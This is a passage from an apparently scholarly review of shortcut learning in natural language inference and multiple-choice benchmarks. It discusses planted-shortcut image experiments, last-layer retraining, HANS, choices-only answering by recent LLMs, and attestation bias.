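Elazar and colleagues summarize the 2022 conclusion as "no reliance" on clues, and their own as reliance that depends on the data and the model. The evidence doesn't support so sharp a contrast, because "no reliance" matches the 2022 paper's title but not the weaker claim in its text. The two studies also share no dataset, since Elazar and colleagues had to drop SNLI.

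The finding that a model trained on SNLI follows most clear changes to the premise therefore still stands, but the newer results limit how far it generalizes. Models trained on MultiNLI with ordinary accuracies between 83% and 91% still gave the old label to roughly a fifth to a third of hypotheses whose premise had become irrelevant. Clues in the hypothesis, unfamiliar pairs, or both could be the cause, since Elazar and colleagues had no control over how strong the clues in their training data were.

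## Training experiments with a planted shortcut

An experimenter who plants a shortcut in the training data can set its strength. They know which rule determines the label, which is the shortcut and how often the two agree, so they can build test examples where only one rule applies or where the two conflict.

### A letter that gives away the label

In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019) planted a shortcut in a very small inference dataset. The premise is a single letter, *a* or *b*, and it entails the hypothesis if the hypothesis starts with the same letter. In the training set, every entailed hypothesis also has the letter *c* attached, which the test set omits.

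| Premise | Hypothesis in training | Hypothesis in the test | Entailed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | ac | a | Yes |
| a | b | b | No |
| b | bc | b | Yes |
| b | a | a | No |

InferSent, a recurrent network that reads the two sentences separately before combining them, trained on 1,000 such examples. It learned to answer "yes" when the hypothesis contained a c and "no" otherwise. No test hypothesis contained a c, so it answered "no" every time and scored 50%.

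A label-changing edit in this dataset keeps the hypothesis "ac" and changes the premise from a to b. The correct answer becomes "no", but a model that relies only on the c still answers "yes". The training set contains no such pair, so training doesn't correct this error.

InferSent could learn the comparison. Belinkov and colleagues also trained two versions with a penalty for predicting the label from the hypothesis alone, one of them using random premises. With a strong enough penalty, both versions labeled all training and test examples correctly.

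On real data the penalty did much less. InferSent trained normally on SNLI scored 68.0% on the hard examples, and the version without random premises scored 1.75 points lower. This result would make sense if the ordinary model already used the premise, though the penalty may also have removed information from the hypothesis that the model needed.

### When the marker sometimes fails

Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which for each example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If a marker always indicates the correct label, a model that uses only the marker can bring this loss arbitrarily close to zero. Once the loss is near zero, comparing the letters as well would barely lower it further, and training hardly changes the model.

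Now suppose that the marker is right on a share $\lambda$ of the examples. A model that reads only the marker does best by giving probability $\lambda$ to the label that the marker indicates, and its average loss is

$$L(\lambda) = -\lambda \ln \lambda - (1-\lambda)\ln(1-\lambda).$$

With $\lambda = 0.95$ this is 0.20, compared with 0.69 for a model with no information about the label. Three quarters of the 0.20 comes from the 5% of examples where the marker is wrong. To remove it, the model has to compare the letters or memorize the exceptions.

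The marker also weakens the training signal for learning the comparison. Each training step changes the model in proportion to the gap between its predicted probability and the correct answer. At $\lambda = 0.95$, that gap is 0.05 when the marker is right and 0.95 when it is wrong, and learning the comparison would help close it in both cases. The average gap is $2\lambda(1-\lambda) = 0.095$, compared with 0.5 when the marker is uninformative. The signal for learning the comparison is therefore $4\lambda(1-\lambda)$ times its normal strength, which is 19% at $\lambda = 0.95$, 4% at 0.99 and zero at 1. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) derive the same factor in *Complexity Matters* for a simple network that has already learned the shortcut.

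SNLI's clues are much weaker than a 95% marker. BERT gets about 70% of the labels right from the hypotheses alone. If no model can do better without the premise, the loss from using only the hypothesis is at least 0.42, twice as much as with the marker. It would be this low only if 40% of the hypotheses fully determined the label and the rest left two labels equally likely. A model trained on SNLI can therefore still lower its loss a lot by using the premise.

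### Birds on the wrong background

The best-known experiments with planted shortcuts use images. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) studies Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photos pasted onto photos of places. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, so the bird is the core feature. The background is the spurious feature, and it matches the bird in 95% of the standard training set, with waterbirds on water and landbirds on land.

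Bird type and background together define four groups, and *worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. A model that relied only on the background would score zero on this measure. Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image network that had already learned to classify the photos in the large ImageNet collection, on several versions of the data. These were its worst-group accuracies, in percent:

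| Training images | Ordinary test images | Birds on plain grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches 50% of the time | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background always matches | 38.4 | 94.6 |
| Birds on plain grey | 75.2 | 95.5 |

A network trained on images whose background always matched the bird classified only 38.4% of the worst group correctly. Guessing would give 50%, so the network must often have based its answer on the background instead of the bird. With the background removed, the same network scored 94.6%, almost as high as one trained on birds without backgrounds.

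A grey background is unlike anything in the training images. The same objection applied to blanking out the premise, but it matters less here because the score is high. Unfamiliar input could explain why a network fails, but it is unlikely to make the network classify birds correctly. However, unfamiliar input can lower scores even without a shortcut. The network trained on grey backgrounds could not have learned to use the background as a clue, yet its worst-group accuracy was 20 points lower on ordinary images than on grey ones.

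Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's scores for a whole image were close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and for the background alone, so the two contributed almost separately. Inference can't work this way because the label depends on how the premise and hypothesis are related. In Belinkov and colleagues' toy data, once the marker is removed, neither the premise nor the hypothesis alone carries any information about the label. In SNLI, the hypothesis contains both the clue and half of the evidence a model needs to judge the pair properly, so we can't test the core feature alone by deleting the hypothesis.

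### Retraining the last layer

A network like ResNet-50 consists of a feature extractor $e$, which turns an input $x$ into a list of numbers, and a last layer $h$, which takes a weighted sum of those numbers to produce the output $h(e(x))$. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the extractor and replaced the last layer with one fitted by logistic regression on a small set of new examples in which all groups were equally common. If the new layer does well on the worst group, the extractor's output must contain the core feature in a form that a weighted sum can recover. Recovering the feature this way is called *decoding* it.

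Replacing the network's last layer raised worst-group accuracy on the standard Waterbirds data from 74.9% to 92.9%, so the network had evidently represented the birds well but given the background too much weight.

It is much less clear that the network learned about birds from Waterbirds. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) fitted a new last layer to a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, and it reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.2%. A network trained on Waterbirds without first learning ImageNet reached only 6.9%, and a new last layer raised that to just 53.9%. Waterbirds has fewer than 5,000 training images, so most of the knowledge about birds must have come from ImageNet. The high score on grey backgrounds therefore shows that training on a perfect shortcut didn't erase the core feature, but it is little evidence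 of whether a network can learn that feature from such training.

The Dominoes experiments avoid this problem because the network, a smaller ResNet-20, started with random weights. The top half of each image shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the spurious feature. The bottom half determines the label and shows a handwritten 7 or 9 in one version, a coat or a dress in another, and a car or a truck in the third. Kirichenko and colleagues made the top digit agree with the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images.

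When the shortcut matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, the network still learned the core feature well in all three versions. With a new last layer, its worst-group accuracy came close to that of a network trained on the bottom halves alone, even for cars and trucks, which are much harder to tell apart than a 0 and a 1.

At 100%, worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images was zero. For the handwritten 7s and 9s, a new last layer still recovered the core feature with 99% accuracy. A control experiment in the paper's appendix weakens the evidence that the core feature was also recovered well for coats and dresses. The researchers trained a network on the top digits alone, without the bottom halves, and then fitted a new last layer on the complete images. This network could tell 7s from 9s with 92.5% accuracy, coats from dresses with 92.1% and cars from trucks with 61.4%.

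The networks trained on complete images with a perfect shortcut did about as well as this on the clothes and the vehicles, so there is no sign that they had learned anything about either. For cars and trucks, the result was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Training on a perfect shortcut clearly taught the core feature only for the 7s and 9s.

A third dataset, ColorMNIST, has more steps between a weak and a perfect shortcut. A small network sorts handwritten digits into five classes, each of which usually has its own color:

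| Share of images with the usual color | Worst-group accuracy (%) | With a new last layer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1 | 93.8 |
| 90% | 66.0 | 92.6 |
| 95% | 40.8 | 91.6 |
| 99.5% | 0.0 | 80.4 |
| 100% | 0.0 | 77.3 |

A network trained without any link between color and class scored 94.5%. As the shortcut became more reliable, the network's answers got worse long before its representation of the digits did. The paper gives no control like the one for Dominoes, so some of the 77.3% in the last row may have required no training on digit shapes.

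### Representing a feature and using it

The phrase "the model uses the premise" can mean three different things, and these experiments measure each of them. A network may *represent* the core feature, meaning that a new last layer can decode it. The feature may *affect the output*, meaning that changing it changes the network's probabilities. The feature may also *override the shortcut*, meaning that the network gives the correct answer when the shortcut indicates a different one.

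A feature that determines the prediction must affect the output, and one that affects the output must be represented somewhere in the network, but the reverse doesn't hold. The Waterbirds network trained with a background that perfectly predicted the label represented the bird, and the bird affected its output, but its predictions often followed the background when the two conflicted. The Dominoes network trained with a perfectly predictive shortcut digit represented the 7s and 9s, but its predictions never followed them in the worst group.

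Another test is needed to show whether such a feature has any effect at all. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) had already run one in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, using similar images of digits above cars and trucks. They replaced one half of each image with the same half of another, randomly chosen image, much as Elazar and colleagues later did with premises. They then measured how well the network's scores still separated the two classes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Replacing the digits reduced this measure from 1.0 to 0.5. Replacing the vehicles left it at 1.0 and hardly changed the scores themselves, so the vehicles had practically no effect on the output.

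If an SNLI hypothesis contains a clue to the old label, editing the premise to change the correct label tests whether the core feature outweighs the clue. This is the most demanding of the three, so the edits for which RoBERTa predicted the new label in 2022 are also evidence for the other two. The edits for which it didn't are harder to interpret. The model may not have represented the relation between the sentences, or it may have represented it but given the clue more weight.

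Decoding has the opposite limitation. The new last layer is trained on examples in which the shortcut no longer works, while the original was not. As with the partial-input baseline, the result therefore describes a different model from the one in question. It shows what information was available to the original model, but not whether that model used it.

Failing to decode a feature isn't conclusive either, because changing more of the network may still make it decodable. Image networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify objects by texture when texture and shape conflict, and ResNet-50 followed the shape only 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised that rate to 34.0% by retraining the last layer on images without the usual textures. Training the whole network on such images gives 81.4%.

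### Negation in MultiNLI

Both teams also used last-layer retraining on MultiNLI, where the shortcut occurs naturally because hypotheses with a negation word such as "no" or "never" are usually contradictions. The examples are divided into six groups by their label (one of three) and whether the hypothesis contains a negation word. Only 3,513 of the about 206,000 training examples have an entailed or neutral hypothesis with a negation word.

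BERT gave negation too much weight, but its worst-group accuracy was still 65.9%. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a new last layer raised this to 74.7% and lowered average accuracy by less than a percentage point.

They also trained networks without any examples from the rare groups, so that the shortcut had no exceptions. For comparison, the table includes CivilComments, where BERT must recognize toxic comments and the shortcut is whether a comment mentions an identity such as "white" or "Muslim". The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent.

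| Dataset | Normal training | With a new last layer | No exceptions in training | With a new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 31.9 | 89.9 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 8.4 | 66.5 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 66.0 | 73.0 |

Removing the exceptions badly hurt performance on CivilComments but made no difference on MultiNLI, probably because the shortcuts cover different shares of the examples. Without exceptions, whether a comment mentions an identity always predicts its label in CivilComments. In MultiNLI, only 7% of the hypotheses contain a negation word, so BERT has to learn to classify the other 93% in some other way, and what it learns apparently also works on hypotheses with negation. The paper doesn't specify which MultiNLI groups it removed, but they were presumably the entailed and neutral hypotheses with negation.

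This makes MultiNLI quite unlike Dominoes with a perfect digit. If a clue is missing from most examples, the model still has to learn the task, however reliable the clue is when it appears. SNLI's clues also include many words, none very frequent, that together appear in far more hypotheses than negation does.

### What pretraining contributes

Izmailov and colleagues checked how much of the core feature their language models had before they saw MultiNLI. They fitted a new last layer to each model before and after fine-tuning. The table again gives worst-group accuracy, in percent:

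| Model | New last layer, before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, with a new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 37.4 | 66.1 | 73.8 |
| BERT-large | 34.4 | 70.6 | 76.6 |
| DeBERTa-base | 58.5 | 80.4 | 82.3 |
| DeBERTa-large | 61.8 | 81.2 | 84.8 |

Before fine-tuning, both BERT models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing, so BERT learned most of what a last layer could use for this task from MultiNLI itself, with its shortcut clues left in. On Waterbirds, by contrast, training on ImageNet had already supplied nearly everything the last layer could use. The MultiNLI result is some of the best evidence that data with a shortcut can teach a model more than the shortcut.

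The better models also scored higher without a correction. A new last layer added nearly eight points for BERT-base but only two for DeBERTa-base and under four for DeBERTa-large, so the DeBERTa models seem to have overweighted negation less.

These scores control only for negation. Other clues in the hypotheses remain in both the retraining and the test data, and the new last layer can use them. The models' average accuracy is stronger evidence that they use the premise. It was between 82% and 90%, while models that see only MultiNLI's hypotheses reach about 55% to 61%.

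Pretraining was still essential. When Izmailov and colleagues trained BERT-base on MultiNLI from random weights, its average accuracy was 59.1%, about what a hypothesis-only model gets. Its worst-group accuracy was 26.0%, which rose to 45.4% with a new last layer. This model was trained on the same sentence pairs as the pretrained one, but it may have learned little from the premise.

Methods designed to counter shortcuts had little effect on what the models represented. Group DRO, the best-known of them, minimizes the loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss. It raised BERT's worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI from 67.5% to 73.5%, but training a new last layer after ordinary training reached 72.6%. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that group DRO mostly improves the weights in the last layer.

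### A few hundred exceptions

Some shortcuts in NLI involve both sentences, like the "camera" clue that Feng and colleagues found. In MultiNLI, a hypothesis that repeats the words of the premise is usually entailed. HANS, the test set from *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, contains exceptions to this pattern. For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" does not entail "The manager saw the tourists", though every word of the hypothesis is in the premise.

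Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, asked why pretrained models do better on HANS than other models. MultiNLI contains 727 exceptions, pairs in which the premise includes every word of the hypothesis but doesn't entail it, or about one training example in 540. After training on MultiNLI, BERT-base scored 62.5% on HANS, RoBERTa-base 74.1% and RoBERTa-large 77.1%. A BERT trained from random weights scored 49.9%, no better than guessing, even though it had seen the same 727 pairs.

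To test whether the exceptions mattered, Tu and colleagues removed the non-entailed pairs with the highest overlap, 6.4% of the training set. Most of the pretrained models then also scored close to 50% on HANS. Removing as many examples at random did not lower their scores. The models therefore needed both pretraining and exceptions in the training data. Since 6.4% is about 25,000 examples, far more than the 727 with complete overlap, pairs with high but incomplete overlap must have helped too.

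The exceptions also took longer to learn. BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI leveled off after about three passes through the training data, while its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. This fits the loss calculation, because a shortcut that works on most examples weakens the signal for learning anything else. Stopping training when ordinary accuracy levels off may produce a model that depends more on the shortcut than necessary.

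A few hundred exceptions to a shortcut aren't always enough to stop models from relying on it. QQP, the dataset of question pairs, has 247 pairs with exactly the same words but different meanings, yet models trained on it scored only 36% to 43% on a version of PAWS made from pairs of this kind. Tu and colleagues then trained models on examples from each test set. The models quickly reached 100% on HANS, whose sentences come from a handful of templates, but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS, whose sentences are longer and more complex, even with about 12,000 examples.

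### When networks fail to learn the core feature

The loss calculation shows when a core feature would help, but a network may still not find it. Shah and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial data. They measured a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces that a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. One feature needed one piece, and the other 49 needed four each because the two classes alternated in five bands. When all the features predicted the label perfectly, the networks used only the simple one.

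The networks relied on the simple feature even when it was less predictive than the others. In that version, it carried no information on 10% of the examples, so a model that used it alone could be right at most 95% of the time, while a model that used any one of the other features could be right every time.

The remaining loss here is about 0.07, a tenth of the 0.69 for a model with no information. A Dominoes digit that matches the label 99% of the time leaves even less, 0.06, and ResNet-20 still learned the core feature, so the size of the remaining loss can't be the whole explanation. The banded features also weren't too hard in themselves, since Shah and colleagues note that networks learn them quickly in practice.

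This tendency is called *simplicity bias*. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later gave a rigorous account of it for such networks. The features a network comes to represent also depend on how easily they can be decoded before training. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, used images that varied in color, shape and texture. According to Shah and colleagues' summary, training strengthened useful features that were already partly decodable from an untrained network, and could suppress others that were merely correlated with the label.

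Noise in the labels can also keep a network from learning the core feature. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, analyze a linear network with two inputs. One predicts the label through the core feature with an error of variance $\eta_{core}^2$, and the other through the spurious feature with an error of variance $\eta_{spu}^2$. The lowest training loss comes from giving the core feature the weight

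$$\alpha = \frac{\eta_{spu}^2}{\eta_{core}^2 + \eta_{spu}^2}$$

and the spurious feature the rest. If the shortcut's error variance is four times as large as the core feature's, the core feature gets 80% of the weight. If the shortcut is perfect and the labels are noisy, it gets none. Retraining the last layer works well when the core feature has much less noise than the spurious one. When it has more, the new layer has to amplify a weak core signal, which also amplifies the spurious feature. Ye and colleagues found the same pattern on Dominoes with a pretrained network. Training improved the decoded accuracy when the core feature was the less noisy of the two and reduced it when it was the noisier.

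SNLI seems to be on the favorable side. An annotator who reads both sentences chooses the writer's label about 86% of the time, while a model that reads only the hypothesis predicts it about 70% of the time. The comparison is rough because Ye and colleagues' model is linear and predicts a number instead of one of three labels, but the relation between the sentences clearly predicts the label better than the hypothesis alone.

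Qiu and colleagues tracked how models learn over the course of training. Their inputs are strings of 1s and −1s. In one set of experiments, the core feature is the product of ten entries, and this product is the label. Changing any one of the ten changes the label, so no part of the core feature is useful without the others. The comparison of two letters in Belinkov and colleagues' data is the smallest case of this. The shortcut is the product of four other entries, which agrees with the label on a fraction $\lambda$ of examples.

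The simpler the shortcut and the more often it was right, the longer the network usually took to learn the core feature. The delay was small up to a certain value of $\lambda$, then grew suddenly. Even at $\lambda = 0.99$, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly when it had an unlimited supply of new examples. With a fixed training set, slower learning led to worse results.

The network also kept the shortcut after it had learned the core feature. Some of its neurons had specialized in the shortcut early on and others developed the core feature later. Retraining the last layer worked mainly by reducing the weights of the first kind. If the core feature contributes $\gamma_c$ to the network's output and the shortcut contributes $\gamma_s$, the average loss is

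$$-\lambda \ln \phi(\gamma_c + \gamma_s) - (1-\lambda)\ln \phi(\gamma_c - \gamma_s),$$

where $\phi(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns an output into a probability. The best value of $\gamma_s$ is zero only if $\gamma_c$ is infinite. For any network that is less than certain about the core feature, some reliance on the shortcut lowers the training loss.

When $\lambda = 0.95$ and the core feature alone would give the correct label a probability of 95% ($\gamma_c = 3$), the best $\gamma_s$ is about 1.6. The correct label then gets 99% when the two features agree and 81% when they conflict, so the network still predicts the correct label in a conflict, but with less confidence. If the core feature alone would give only 73% ($\gamma_c = 1$), the best $\gamma_s$ is about 2.2, and the correct label gets 24% in a conflict. The network then predicts the shortcut's label, although the core feature still affects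 the output.

The balance shifts from the shortcut to the core feature when the core feature alone would give the correct label about 86% of the time. With a shortcut that is right 99% of the time, the shift happens at 93%. A single model could therefore follow a new premise when the inference is easy for it and fall back on the shortcut when the inference is hard, even if it had learned the best possible balance between the core feature and the shortcut for its training data.

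## Large language models: answering without the question, and premises that contradict memory

The networks in these experiments learned their task from a single training set that contained the shortcut. A large language model usually gets benchmark items only in a prompt, with a few worked examples or none, so it has had little chance to learn which words go with which label in that benchmark. It can still answer without using all of the input if the choices in a multiple-choice item reveal which one is correct, or if it learned the answer from its training text and so doesn't need the premise or picture in the prompt.

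The distinction between target and context also applies to both of these cases. In a multiple-choice item, the choices are the target and the question is the context. When the answer comes from memory, the target is a statement or question about something well known, and the context is a text or image that may contradict what is usually true. In this second case, a label-changing edit has to make the context contradict the model's memory rather than a clue in a dataset.

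### Two questions with the same choices

Language models beat random guessing on several multiple-choice benchmarks even when the prompt leaves out the question. In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) asked whether this ability explains models' leaderboard rankings. Their test follows the same logic as the 2022 test of RoBERTa, which Rudinger co-wrote. It requires pairs of questions with the same choices but different correct answers.

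Convincing wrong answers are hard to write, even for experts, and a model that writes them may add clues of its own. Balepur and Rudinger therefore searched six existing datasets on everyday and school-science knowledge, with 7,611 questions in all:

1. Treat each question as a point in a graph.
2. Connect two questions if the correct answer to each means the same as one of the wrong answers to the other. (A sentence-comparison model decides this, with a strict threshold.)
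3. Pick the largest possible set of connections in which no question occurs twice.
4. For each connection, give both questions the same two choices, namely their two correct answers.

In the paper's example, "the sun" is the correct answer to one question and "the rain" to the other. Step 2 makes the wrong answer plausible because whoever wrote the original question had already used an equivalent wrong answer. Three doctoral students compared 50 of the results with randomly paired answers, and all three found the mined wrong answers more plausible.

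The search produced 820 questions, or 410 pairs. They aren't representative of the original set, because two of the six datasets, Physical IQa and Social IQa, supply half of the original questions but only 57 of the 820.

Balepur and Rudinger then ran twelve open models from 2023 and 2024, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Gemma, on the original questions and on the mined pairs. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau. If $C$ is the number of pairs of models that come in the same order on both tests, and $D$ the number that swap places, then

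$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}.$$

Kendall's tau was 0.88 with five worked examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten. The twelve models form 66 pairs, so only four pairs changed order with five examples and three with ten.

### What stable ranks leave open

Balepur and Rudinger reason that a model that relied on the choices much more than the others would fall in the ranking on the mined pairs. None of the twelve models did, so they conclude that none is a "choices-only cheater". This argument about the ranking is sound. In the abstract, they also claim that the models "do not exhibit reliance on choice-only shortcuts" when given the question, but this doesn't follow, because all twelve could rely on the choices to a similar degree.

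A simple calculation shows how. Suppose that a model answers a share $k$ of the questions correctly by using the question, and falls back on the choices for the rest. On the original test, the choices alone lead to the correct answer with probability $s$. On the mined pairs they do so half the time, because whichever choice looks better is correct for one question and wrong for the other. The two accuracies are

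$$A_{\text{original}} = k + (1-k)s, \qquad A_{\text{pairs}} = k + \frac{1-k}{2}.$$

Both scores rise with $k$, so if $s$ is the same for every model, the two rankings are identical. With $s = 0.4$, three models that use the question 10%, 30% and 50% of the time would score 46%, 58% and 70% on the original test and 55%, 65% and 75% on the pairs. Tau would be 1, even though the weakest model ignores the question 90% of the time. In the actual results, models that ranked higher with the question also tended to score higher without it, which would also keep the ranks stable.

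Absolute accuracy on the pairs is more informative. By the same reasoning as for RoBERTa and the edited premises, a model with accuracy $a$ must answer both questions correctly in at least a fraction $2a - 1$ of the pairs. A model with 90% accuracy would get both right in at least 80% of the pairs, which it can hardly do without the question. With 60% accuracy, the minimum would be only 20%.

A second limitation would apply even to a high score. Both choices in a mined pair were written as correct answers. If correct answers in these datasets tend to be more specific than wrong ones, for example, a model could use this clue on the original test but not on the pairs, where both choices have it. The mined pairs may therefore only remove a clue, whereas the hand-edited premises made one point to the wrong answer. A model that uses the question only when the choices give no clue would still do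 well on the mined pairs.

### Reasoning models without the question

The twelve models of 2024 needed worked examples in the prompt to do better than guessing when they saw only the choices, but newer models a year later did not. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested another twelve models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They used 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (college subjects) and SuperGPQA (graduate subjects). Each model answered with and without the question, and with and without writing out its reasoning first. The researchers told the models to use any strategy necessary.

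All of the models did far better than chance without the question. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, where guessing among four choices gives about 25%. A model would get the same score if it were certain of the answer to 41% of the questions and guessed the rest. The paper's appendix gives figures for six of the other models. These are their accuracies from the choices alone, in percent:

| Model | ARC | ARC, with reasoning | MMLU | MMLU, with reasoning |
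|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 45.3 | 48.4 | 41.7 | 44.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.1 | 53.5 | 46.5 | 45.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.4 | 52.9 | 42.6 | 49.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.1 | 51.8 | 45.7 | 48.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43.3 | 44.4 | 39.7 | 38.9 |
| Command R | 45.3 | 44.4 | 38.8 | 40.4 |

Reasoning improved GPT-5 mini by more than six points on both benchmarks and the other models by much less, if at all. It raised choices-only accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. It helped more often when the question was included, with 27 improvements out of 36 according to the introduction and 25 significant ones according to the results section. Most likely, two of the 27 were too small to count as significant, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

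Balepur and colleagues also varied how long three of the models reasoned. Longer reasoning barely improved accuracy when the models saw only the answer choices, and the researchers suggest that the models solve these items in much the same way however long they reason. But in the appendix, longer reasoning didn't significantly improve accuracy with the question either, so this result is weak evidence about choices-only answering in particular.

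Changes to the prompt made little difference. Adding "I don't know" as a fifth choice lowered accuracy in 17 of 24 comparisons, but always by less than five points, so the models evidently treated these items as solvable.

On SuperGPQA, three models (GPT-5 mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R) answering without reasoning scored only slightly higher with the question and choices than with the choices alone. The models could therefore be relying largely on the choices even when they see the question. They could also be using the question to answer one set of items correctly, while the choices alone lead them to the correct answer on a different set of similar size. With reasoning, the gap widened noticeably.

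### Guessing the missing question

In NLI, hypothesis-only models succeeded mostly by using individual words such as "nobody", which does not count as understanding. A modern model can instead succeed by guessing the missing question. Given only the choices oil, coal, trees and aluminum, one model in the 2025 study listed how they differ, noted that trees are the only renewable resource, guessed that the question asked for one, and chose trees. To do this, it needed the knowledge that the item was meant to test.

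To find out how common this is, one of the researchers read 180 choices-only reasoning traces on ARC from three models and sorted their strategies into five types. A second researcher independently labeled 20 of the traces and agreed on 93% of the labels. Four types use relevant knowledge: recalling facts about the choices, eliminating choices that are false in themselves, noticing how the choices relate to each other, and inferring the question. The fifth covers shallow cues, as when a model prefers 1.5 because it is the "messiest" number on the list. The traces contained shallow cues, but the other strategies were more common.

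In a regression on the ARC traces, a shallow cue roughly halved the odds of a correct answer. The paper also calls inconsistent traces a significant sign of failure, but its table gives a p-value of 0.067. On MMLU, no strategy predicted success or failure. Trying to infer the question made no difference to the odds on either benchmark, but inferring the right question did. When the model's answer was correct, the inferred question matched the original in 83% of cases on ARC and 77% on MMLU, compared with 9% and 13% when the answer was wrong.

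One explanation for the high match rates is that the models had seen the benchmarks during training. The researchers can't rule this out, though none of the inferred questions repeated the original word for word. School-science questions are also fairly predictable. Someone who has read many of them could probably guess the question from the answer choices oil, coal, trees and aluminum.

A high choices-only score can therefore mean that a benchmark has poorly written distractors, that a model is good at reconstructing the question from the choices, or both. The hypothesis-only score on SPR was ambiguous in the same way, but the ambiguity is worse with large language models because they have learned much more from their training data.

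Editing the choices can help to show how a model answers correctly without the question. One ARC item asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, with the choices car engine, refrigerator, frying pan and glass bottle. Given only the choices, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly picked the car engine, on the grounds that the other items belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model picked the glass bottle as the new odd one out, so its first answer had not depended on chemistry.

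### Reasoning traces as evidence

All of this depends on the traces reflecting how the models reached their answers, which Balepur and colleagues checked in three ways. Most models gave the same answer with and without written reasoning far more often than chance would predict. GPT-5 could identify a model's chosen answer from its trace alone more than 90% of the time. When the researchers altered 42 ARC items, for instance by duplicating the correct choice or inserting "banana", the three models either changed their answer or mentioned the alteration.

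These checks could have exposed badly misleading traces, but a trace can pass them without having caused the answer. If a model gives the same answer when it writes no reasoning, the reasoning may well be a justification added afterwards. It is also easy to predict that a model chose C from a text that ends by arguing for C, whether or not the argument caused the choice. The third check is the strongest because it changes the input, but a duplicated choice or a banana is easy to notice, and a model that mentions one might still omit a subtler cue. The researchers treat the traces as "soft evidence".

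The result on inferred questions depends less on this assumption. The model never saw the original question, so the match between that question and the one inferred in its trace shows that the model could work out the question from the choices, even if it didn't choose its answer that way.

The researchers also read traces from the same items with the question included, which are more direct evidence of whether models use the question when they have it. The models still recalled facts and eliminated choices. Shallow cues appeared too, but normally after the model had already solved the item. In a question about a turtle's speed, for example, one trace included the comment that some of the choices were too fast to be plausible. If the traces are accurate, the model used this shortcut to check its answer. No one has yet confirmed this on a large scale by replacing the question and keeping the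 choices, as Balepur and Rudinger did with the older models.

### Hypotheses already in memory

Models can similarly rely on memory instead of the premise in an inference problem. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) studied LLaMA-65B, PaLM-540B and GPT-3.5. The last is the version of GPT-3 whose attentiveness Elazar and colleagues measured. They asked each model whether a hypothesis was true, false or unknown, without giving it a premise. If the model answered "true", they counted the hypothesis as *attested*, meaning that the model's training text probably supports it. *Attestation bias* is a model's tendency to say that the premise entails an attested hypothesis, whatever the premise is.

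The researchers' main dataset was Levy/Holt, a set of short sentence pairs in which both sentences are about the same two things. In one pair, the premise is "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" and the hypothesis is "George Bush is a politician from Texas". To remove the entailment, the researchers replaced the premise's verb phrase with a random one that fits the same kinds of names, giving "George Bush resided in Texas". The hypothesis is still true, but the new premise no longer supports it.

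The models still often answered that the premise entailed the hypothesis, and they made this mistake about twice as often when the hypothesis was attested (1.9 times for LLaMA, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM). These premises are less strange than the random ones in the Counterfactual Attentiveness Test, because both sentences still mention Bush and Texas. The model therefore can't detect the swap from a change of subject, and unfamiliar input is a less likely cause of the errors.

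Some answers counted as errors were correct, because the new premise entailed the hypothesis by accident. In a manual check, this was true of 9.6% of the new premises, while 86.6% did not entail the hypothesis and the rest were undecided. If the accidental entailments were equally common among attested and unattested hypotheses, they made the ratios too small, since subtracting the same number of correct answers from the numerator and denominator increases a ratio above 1.

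Attested hypotheses may differ from the others in more ways than their presence in training text. The researchers therefore also changed the names and kept everything else, which preserves the label. If India exports tons of rice, then India exports rice, and the same holds for Helsinki and apples. The table shows how many of the true entailments each model recognized, in percent:

| Names in both sentences | LLaMA-65B | GPT-3.5 | PaLM-540B |
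|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.4 | 92.3 | 76.2 |
| Placeholders such as "location X" | 66.9 | 75.7 | 50.8 |
| Rare real names | 63.8 | 66.5 | 58.7 |
| Common real names | 53.7 | 55.3 | 52.4 |

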